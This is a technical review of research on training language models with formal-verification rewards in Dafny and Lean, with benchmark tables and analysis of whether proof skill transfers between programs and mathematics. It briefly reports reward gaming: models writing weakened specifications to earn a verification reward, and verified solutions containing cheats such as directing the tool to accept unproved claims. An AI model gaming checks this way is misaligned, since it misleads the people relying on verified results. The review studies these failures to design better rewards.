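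They compared this method with the same training without new specifications, and with AlphaVerus, an earlier system that they used without further training. In one setting, training started from a separate collection of 274 problems. In the other, it started from the specifications of the test problems themselves, without their solutions. The scores are the percentages of problems solved with one attempt:

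| Method | Starting specifications | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus | none | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| No new specifications | separate collection | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | separate collection | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| No new specifications | test problems | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | test problems | 36.8 | 19.1 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 9.6x" compares 36.8 with 3.8 per cent. The baseline is very weak and scored lower than AlphaVerus did without training. It had little to learn from because it used only 78 MBPP problems and had few successes. The fairer comparison uses the separate collection, where proposing new specifications multiplied the score by 2.3 on MBPP and 1.5 on HumanEval. Those gains are still large, and they can't come from learning to respond to error messages because the model gets only one attempt.

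The improvement depended on checking the solutions. When the researchers trained on every generated program, including those the verifier rejected, the MBPP score fell from 25.3 to 11.3 per cent, about the same as without new specifications. However, they compared the verifier only with no check at all. Filtering the programs by tests might have kept part of the benefit.

The difficulty labels mattered less. The solver succeeded on 55 per cent of attempts at specifications meant to be easy and 36 per cent at those meant to be hard, so the proposer could control difficulty only roughly. Removing the labels lowered the average score by 5.6 per cent in relative terms, while always showing the proposer the same examples lowered it by 10.6 per cent.

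### Writing the specification for a given program

Yan and colleagues reversed the task, so their models receive a program and write its specification and loop invariants. Execution traces don't include this step, because a specification has to describe every run and a trace records only one.

To keep human annotation to a minimum, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate Python programs into Dafny and write specifications for them, repairing each one for up to ten rounds until Dafny accepted it. Together with some existing Dafny code, this gave about 20,000 programs. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on a small part of this collection, then used reinforcement learning on another 4,500 programs. The models wrote their answers without any reasoning in words.

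Rewarding only verification made the specifications worse, because the models left out whatever was hard to prove. For the linear search, a specification with only the first postcondition, `0 <= i <= a.Length`, would earn the full reward. The researchers therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as Claude's. If $P$ and $Q$ are Claude's precondition and postcondition, and $P'$ and $Q'$ are the model's, Dafny must prove

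$$P \Rightarrow P' \qquad\text{and}\qquad P \Rightarrow (Q' \Rightarrow Q)$$

The first condition means that the model's specification allows every input that Claude's does. The second means that it guarantees at least as much about the result. In one example, Claude's specification guaranteed only that the result is not negative, while the model's gave the exact result, $k-n$. Claude's specification is therefore a minimum that a model can exceed.

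To test transfer, Yan and colleagues built DafnyComp, a set of programs that each chain together several functions from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, so the specifications have to account for how the functions affect one another. Dafny accepted the 14-billion-parameter model's specifications for 8.3 per cent of 300 such programs after fine-tuning and 14.0 per cent after reinforcement learning, compared with 2.7 per cent for Claude's.

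The improvement from 25 programs to 42 is probably real, but the test is closer to the training data than "out of domain" suggests. Claude helped write both the training programs and the DafnyComp programs, so they may share a style. GPT-4o produced almost no acceptable specifications for either collection, yet it did about as well as the fine-tuned model on DafnyBench. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o had seen DafnyBench in training. Another explanation is that their own models had learned the conventions of programs translated by Claude.

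For about 8 per cent of programs, the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote at least one meaningful postcondition in 128 attempts that the fine-tuned model never wrote in its own 128. One of these postconditions gave an exact formula for every element of a program's output, which Claude's specification had left out. This is some evidence that a verifier reward, combined with a check on the strength of specifications, can teach a model to describe what programs do in general.

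### Are verifier rewards better than test rewards?

None of these three projects trained a model on test rewards alone. The closest is an extension of the SWE-Proof experiment, in which Ma and colleagues asked the model to change the real Python project as well as write a verified program. The share of problems fixed, judged by the project's hidden tests, rose from 59.6 to 72.5 per cent.

Training also rewarded the model for passing those tests, so this gain cannot be credited to the proofs. The bonus was 3 for a complete fix and 2 for a complete proof. A run with the test reward alone would show whether the proofs added anything. In a run without the specialist, the model was still rewarded for both fixes and proofs, but the share of problems fixed showed no significant upward trend.

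The case for verifier rewards is stronger for errors that tests miss. Ma, Mikek and colleagues examined code changes by Claude Opus 4.8 that had passed every hidden test, and found that about a quarter of them gave wrong results on some inputs. Training on those tests would have rewarded all of these faulty changes. Giving Claude a correct formal specification raised the share of problems fixed from 85.0 to 95.1 per cent, but asking it to write its own specification first brought no gain. The supplied specifications may have helped partly by clarifying vague problem descriptions, since the system that wrote them had seen the correct fixes and the tests.

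A stricter reward doesn't always produce a better model. In Zhang's experiment, replacing about three tests per problem with about a hundred made almost no difference to small models' programs. Strict rewards can also be too hard to earn. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes models that had to support their answers to logic problems with complete Lean proofs. They earned the proof reward on 13.8 per cent of problems in one set and 4.4 per cent in a harder one. Their answers were less accurate than those of models rewarded only for the final answer.

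A fair comparison would also need to measure how often each model's programs are correct on inputs that neither reward checked during training, and how well each model predicts what unfamiliar programs do. The share of programs verified would be less informative. Running a program ignores its loop invariants, so writing them doesn't increase a test reward, and the model trained with the verifier reward would almost certainly score higher on that measure. SWE-Proof would suit this experiment because every problem comes with both tests and a specification.

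## Do proof skills transfer between programs and mathematics?

Training with Dafny also improved models' performance with Verus, but both tools are for proving programs correct. There is almost no evidence that training on programs helps a model prove mathematical theorems. Models trained on mathematical proofs do somewhat better than general models at proofs about programs, though some of that advantage may come from knowing Lean well. The strongest current systems do both kinds of proof very well, but their performance doesn't show where the ability came from.

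### Two theorems in Lean

Lean can express both kinds of theorem, so they are easy to compare. This is a well-known inequality of the kind that appears in mathematics competitions, with its proof:

```
theorem sum_sq (a b c : ℝ) :
    a*b + b*c + c*a ≤ a^2 + b^2 + c^2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b), sq_nonneg (b - c), sq_nonneg (c - a)]
```

The right side minus the left side equals

$$\tfrac12\left[(a-b)^2+(b-c)^2+(c-a)^2\right]$$

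which can't be negative. `sq_nonneg` is a lemma (a proved statement that other proofs can use) from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. It states that a square is never negative. `nlinarith` is a *tactic*, a command that carries out part of a proof, and here it does the algebra. The only idea needed is to think of the three squares.

The program theorem comes from Lohn and Welleck (2024), in *miniCodeProps*, who collected 201 Lean statements about small programs. One program inserts a number into a list, in front of the first larger number. The theorem is that the list gets longer by one:

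```
def ins : Nat → List Nat → List Nat
  | n, []      => [n]
  | n, x :: xs => if n < x then n :: x :: xs else x :: ins n xs

theorem ins_length (n : Nat) (xs : List Nat) :
    (ins n xs).length = xs.length + 1
```

Here `x :: xs` means the list that starts with `x` and continues with `xs`. Mathlib has no lemmas about `ins`, so the proof has to start from the definition. GPT-4 found a short proof by induction on the list:

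- If the list is empty, the result is `[n]`, which has length 1.
- If the list starts with an `x` larger than `n`, the program puts `n` in front, which adds one element.
- Otherwise, the program keeps `x` and inserts `n` into the rest. The induction hypothesis is that the theorem holds for the rest, so the rest gets longer by one, and so does the whole list.

Proofs about programs and proofs in mathematics both use induction. But induction and loop invariants are not enough for proofs about programs that run on real machines. The type `Nat` has no largest number, whereas an ordinary program stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a sum may not fit. The proof then has to show that every intermediate sum does fit.

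*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why skill at mathematical proof might not transfer to programs. Training data contains many mathematical proofs in ordinary language, but hardly any explanations of why a program meets its specification. Each program introduces its own functions, which no library covers. The most useful tactics also differ, because proofs about programs need more induction and case analysis and less algebra. The first reason is somewhat overstated, since algorithms textbooks do use loop invariants to prove programs correct, but such proofs are much rarer than mathematical ones.

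### From code to mathematical proof

Code had a small and mixed effect on mathematics with checkable final answers, and there is even less evidence on formal proofs. In their 2022 paper on HyperTree Proof Search, a system for proving theorems, Lample and colleagues found that pretraining on mathematics papers from arXiv alone worked better than pretraining on a mixture that also included GitHub. The mixture also contained other kinds of text, so code may not have caused the difference.

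The evidence from Llemma, a 2023 mathematics model, seems more favourable to training on code, but it is inconclusive. Its developers started from Code Llama, which had already trained heavily on programs, and trained it further on mathematical papers, web pages and code. The resulting model could prove some theorems in Lean. They did not train a second version from a model that had seen less code, so how much Code Llama's training on programs contributed is unknown.

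A limited search found no newer experiment that trained copies of a model with and without programs in their training data and compared their formal proofs. Researchers running one would also need to check why proofs failed, because Lean is itself a programming language, and a model that had read more code might make fewer syntax errors without choosing better proof steps.

### From formal data to coding and mathematics

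Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Informal to Formal*, asked whether training on formal material improves ordinary coding and mathematics. They collected verified proofs and system models from GitHub in five formal languages, including Lean, Dafny and Coq (another proof assistant). They then had GPT-4o describe this material in words, which produced about 14,000 request-and-answer pairs for training. In four fifths of them, the request describes one part of a proof and the answer is that part in the formal language.

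They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on one of two general collections, with or without the formal pairs. UltraChat contains conversations on many topics, while Tulu 3 also aims to teach mathematics and coding. The scores are in per cent:

| Fine-tuning data | MATH | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 17.5 | 61.3 | 62.6 | 19.5 | 36.4 | 39.5 |
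| UltraChat and formal pairs | 16.2 | 62.3 | 62.1 | 31.7 | 35.2 | 41.5 |
| Tulu 3 | 27.4 | 75.8 | 62.5 | 64.0 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| Tulu 3 and formal pairs | 29.5 | 75.4 | 63.2 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 55.8 |

The paper reports average gains of 1.37 to 5.15 per cent, but these are relative to the starting scores. In percentage points, the averages rose by about 0.8 with Tulu 3 and 2.0 with UltraChat.

The UltraChat gain came entirely from HumanEval, where the model solved 52 of the 164 problems instead of 32. Without HumanEval, the model's average score would have fallen by half a point. Its MBPP score also fell slightly, which is odd if it had become better at programming. In HumanEval, the model completes a function from its beginning, and in some of the formal pairs it completes an unfinished proof. Perhaps it only got better at continuing what it was given.

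With Tulu 3, the formal pairs added one solved problem on HumanEval. This suggests that the large jump came from exposure to code, which UltraChat had provided little of. The two baselines aren't enough to isolate the effect of the formal content, because the formal pairs add proofs, program text, strict syntax and more training data together. Cao and colleagues would have needed another version trained on 14,000 ordinary programs with descriptions of the same length.

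The results for mathematics are mixed. MATH scores rose by 2.1 points with Tulu 3 and fell by 1.4 with UltraChat. GSM8K scores changed by smaller amounts, falling with Tulu 3 and rising with UltraChat.

With Tulu 3, training on the formal pairs raised the share of Lean proof parts that the model wrote correctly from 6.1 to 27.3 per cent. But Cao and colleagues didn't separate theorems about programs from theorems about mathematics, so the result doesn't show whether practice with one kind helped with the other.

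### From mathematical proof to program proof

When Lohn and Welleck introduced their benchmark in 2024, they noted that nobody knew whether methods developed for mathematics would work on programs. They tested GPT-4o and a small model trained on proofs from Mathlib. Both proved some easy statements, such as the one about `ins`, but the tested methods failed on nearly all the harder ones, which concerned unusual sorting algorithms and whether programs stop.

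Clearer evidence of transfer came a year later. On the VERINA tasks, Ye and colleagues found that Goedel Prover V2, a model specialized in mathematical proof, wrote a correct proof in one attempt for 11.2 per cent of the programs, compared with 4.9 per cent for the best general model. With Lean's error messages and up to 64 rounds of correction, the success rate reached 20.1 per cent.

Li and colleagues compared newer general models with four specialized provers, giving each 128 attempts per theorem. They used VERINA and two other sets of Lean tasks, CLEVER and AlgoVeri. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, summarize the results as ranges, in per cent of theorems proved:

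| Benchmark | General models | Specialized provers | Goedel-Code-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 10.6–19.6 | 15.9–24.3 | 68.8 |
| CLEVER | 11.2–23.6 | 23.0–25.5 | 54.0 |
| AlgoVeri | 5.2–18.2 | 19.5–23.4 | 62.3 |

On all three sets, the best specialized prover beat the best general model, even though the general models included GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This is some evidence that training on mathematical proofs helps with proofs about programs. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also tested the models that the provers were trained from. The provers had much more training in writing Lean, so their lead may reflect familiarity with the language more than skill at proof.

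### Why Lean scores were lower

Another way to look for transfer is to compare Lean with languages that developers use mainly for verifying programs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave nine general models a formal specification and asked for a program with a proof. Each model had five attempts at most tasks, with the error messages from earlier attempts. The results are in per cent of tasks solved:

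| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5 | 82.2 |
| Verus | 30.9 | 44.2 |
| Lean | 17.9 | 26.8 |

Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean's low score "probably stems mostly" from models having trained on mathematical theorems rather than on verifying code. If so, training on a lot of mathematical Lean did little to help the models prove programs correct. For Verus, they cite its stricter number types, which force the model to rule out overflow, and the small amount of Verus code available for training.

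The comparison can't confirm the explanation for Lean, because Dafny's solver does much of the proving that Lean leaves to the model, and the tasks differed between languages. One large group of Lean tasks relied on a new feature, and the nine models together solved only 7.6 per cent of them. Without that group, the Lean figure would be about 33 per cent.

*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed the difference in tasks by using matching expert-written specifications in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms, such as finding the maximum flow through a network. The gap remained. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 24.7 per cent in Verus and 7.8 per cent in Lean, and GPT-5.3 Codex solved 42.9 per cent in Dafny and 11.7 per cent in each of the other two. Different problems therefore can't explain the whole gap, but the languages still differ in automation.

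A program counted as solved only if another model classified it as using the requested algorithm. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this check rejected half of the Lean solutions that had passed verification. In general, rejected solutions either contained a cheat, such as an instruction for the tool to accept an unproved claim, or used an easier algorithm that met the same specification.

The errors also differed by language. In Dafny, Gemini soon fixed its syntax and spent most of its 15 rounds of repair on the logic, while in Verus it kept making syntax and type errors. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that do not exist. This fits the argument that programs lack libraries, since a ready-made lemma is often available in mathematics but seldom for a newly written function. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether mathematical training led Gemini to cite nonexistent lemmas.

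### How much of the difference is search?

Li and colleagues trained Goedel-Code-Prover, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, specifically on proofs about programs. It proved 62.0 per cent of the 427 theorems in the three benchmarks, compared with 23.8 per cent for the best specialized prover. But it also worked differently, splitting each theorem into lemmas before trying to prove them, so the gap does not by itself show that mathematical training transfers badly.

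The system scores each proposed split by how much simpler the lemmas are than the original goal. Let $d(G)$ be the number of logical and program operators in the goal, and let $\bar d$ be a smoothed version of the largest such number among the lemmas. The score is

$$S = v\cdot\max\left(1-\frac{\bar d}{d(G)},\,0\right)$$

where $v$ is 1 if Lean confirms that the lemmas imply the goal and random testing finds no counterexample to any of them, and 0 otherwise. In one example, the program finds the only number in a list that occurs once. The goal has 18 operators, and a split gives two lemmas with 7 and 8, so a valid split scores at most $1-8/18=0.56$.

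Random testing found at least one false lemma in 32 to 46 per cent of runs, depending on the benchmark, and so kept the system from trying to prove something false.

Li and colleagues swapped in other models for parts of the system and measured the share of VERINA theorems proved:

| Model that splits the theorem | Model that proves the lemmas | Proved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6 |
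| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4 |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 59.2 |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8 |

Two general models that Li and colleagues had not trained raised their score from 19.6 to 54.4 per cent by splitting the theorem first. Specialized training added another 14.4 points. Most of that training consisted of imitating solutions by stronger models. The reinforcement learning that followed rewarded good splits and added between 1.1 and 3.2 points in a single run.

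The mathematics provers' low scores are weak evidence of how well their skills transfer, because Li and colleagues never tried those provers inside the search their own system used. They also acknowledge that their system used a different amount of computation from the others.

Lean would make a direct test fairly simple. Researchers could train one copy of a model on mathematical theorems and another on the same number of theorems about programs, then test both copies on both kinds of theorem, using the same proof search. Training a third copy on Lean programs without proofs would show how much of any gain came from learning Lean.

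### From tested programs to proof tasks

By October 2026, the older benchmarks had become too easy for the strongest systems. Ganguly and colleagues built EasyProver around Anthropic's Fable 5, a general model, without training it further. An agent can pass a lemma or a proof strategy to other agents, which work separately and return only their results. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents.

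EasyProver proved 669 of the 672 theorems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, and all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also solved all 189 VERINA tasks and proved 597 of the 600 obligations in NTP4VC, a set drawn from industrial verification. Specialized provers had previously proved at most 3 per cent of NTP4VC with eight attempts each.

"Resolved" means EasyProver proved either the theorem or its negation. Some benchmark programs don't meet their specifications, and for those the right result is a disproof. On NTP4VC, EasyProver found 588 proofs and nine disproofs. Li and colleagues had already found counterexamples to 23 of the VERINA theorems by testing them on random inputs.

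To get harder tasks, Ganguly and colleagues built AEGIS, which turns programs that have passed tests into theorems:

1. A coding agent writes a solution to a LeetCode problem in Rust, and the solution must pass the problem's tests.
2. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust program into Lean. The translation keeps details such as limits on the size of numbers and the possibility of reading outside an array.
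3. Lean runs the translated program on the same test inputs, and every output must match. Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 got this far.
4. Another agent reads the problem and the translated program and writes theorems about it. The system asks for some theorems that should be true and some that should be false, such as claims with a missing precondition.
5. After filters remove duplicates and trivial claims, the wording is fixed, and EasyProver tries to prove or disprove each theorem.

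Tests therefore select the programs, but passing them doesn't prove any of the theorems. The proof is about the translated Lean program, and the matching outputs are only evidence that the Rust program behaves the same way.

EasyProver attempted 1,997 of the 2,000 theorems in a sample, with 30 minutes for each. It proved 1,054, or 52.7 per cent of the sample, and left 943 unresolved. It did best on theorems about special cases, such as empty inputs, proving 84.1 per cent of them. It proved 31.0 per cent of the theorems that fully describe what a program requires and guarantees.

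The sample left out theorems written to be false and those that random testing had refuted. Some of the 943 may still be false by accident, because a model wrote them and random testing misses some errors. No prover could prove those, so 52.7 per cent may understate EasyProver's success on true theorems. But EasyProver didn't disprove them in the time allowed either.

At least one unresolved theorem, about a merge sort program, is almost certainly true. Merge sort sorts a list by repeatedly merging short sorted runs into longer ones. The theorem states only that the program finishes without an error on any list of 1 to 50,000 numbers, not that the result is sorted. In ordinary mathematics there would be nothing to prove. For the translated program, the proof has to show that several positions stay within bounds across eight loops and that sums such as `left + 2*width` fit in the machine's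 number type, even where the program then replaces the sum with the length of the list.

EasyProver did prove a similar theorem about a program that sorts the even and odd positions of a list separately. The theorem states that the program succeeds and returns a list of the original length. The proof needed an invariant for the loop that splits the list, stating that after $i$ positions the two parts have lengths $(i+1)/2$ and $i/2$, rounded down. Proving this and similar facts about five other loops took 307 lines of Lean for a 67-line program.

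### What a frontier model can't show

EasyProver's results do not show which training made them possible. Anthropic has not published Fable 5's training data, which may well include programs, mathematical proofs and proofs about programs. A model that learned to prove mathematical theorems and to verify programs separately could score as well as one that learned one skill and applied it to the other. The surrounding system's contribution is also unknown, because Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable 5 with Lean alone.

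EasyProver's drop from 99.6 per cent on PutnamBench to 52.7 per cent on AEGIS also does not show that mathematical skill fails to transfer, because EasyProver was almost perfect on VERINA and NTP4VC, which are also about programs. It had trouble with long theorems about machine-translated code, where much of the proof is bookkeeping. AEGIS could supply program theorems for the direct comparison of training data described above, since Lean checks every answer, but Ganguly and colleagues have so far used it only to test EasyProver.
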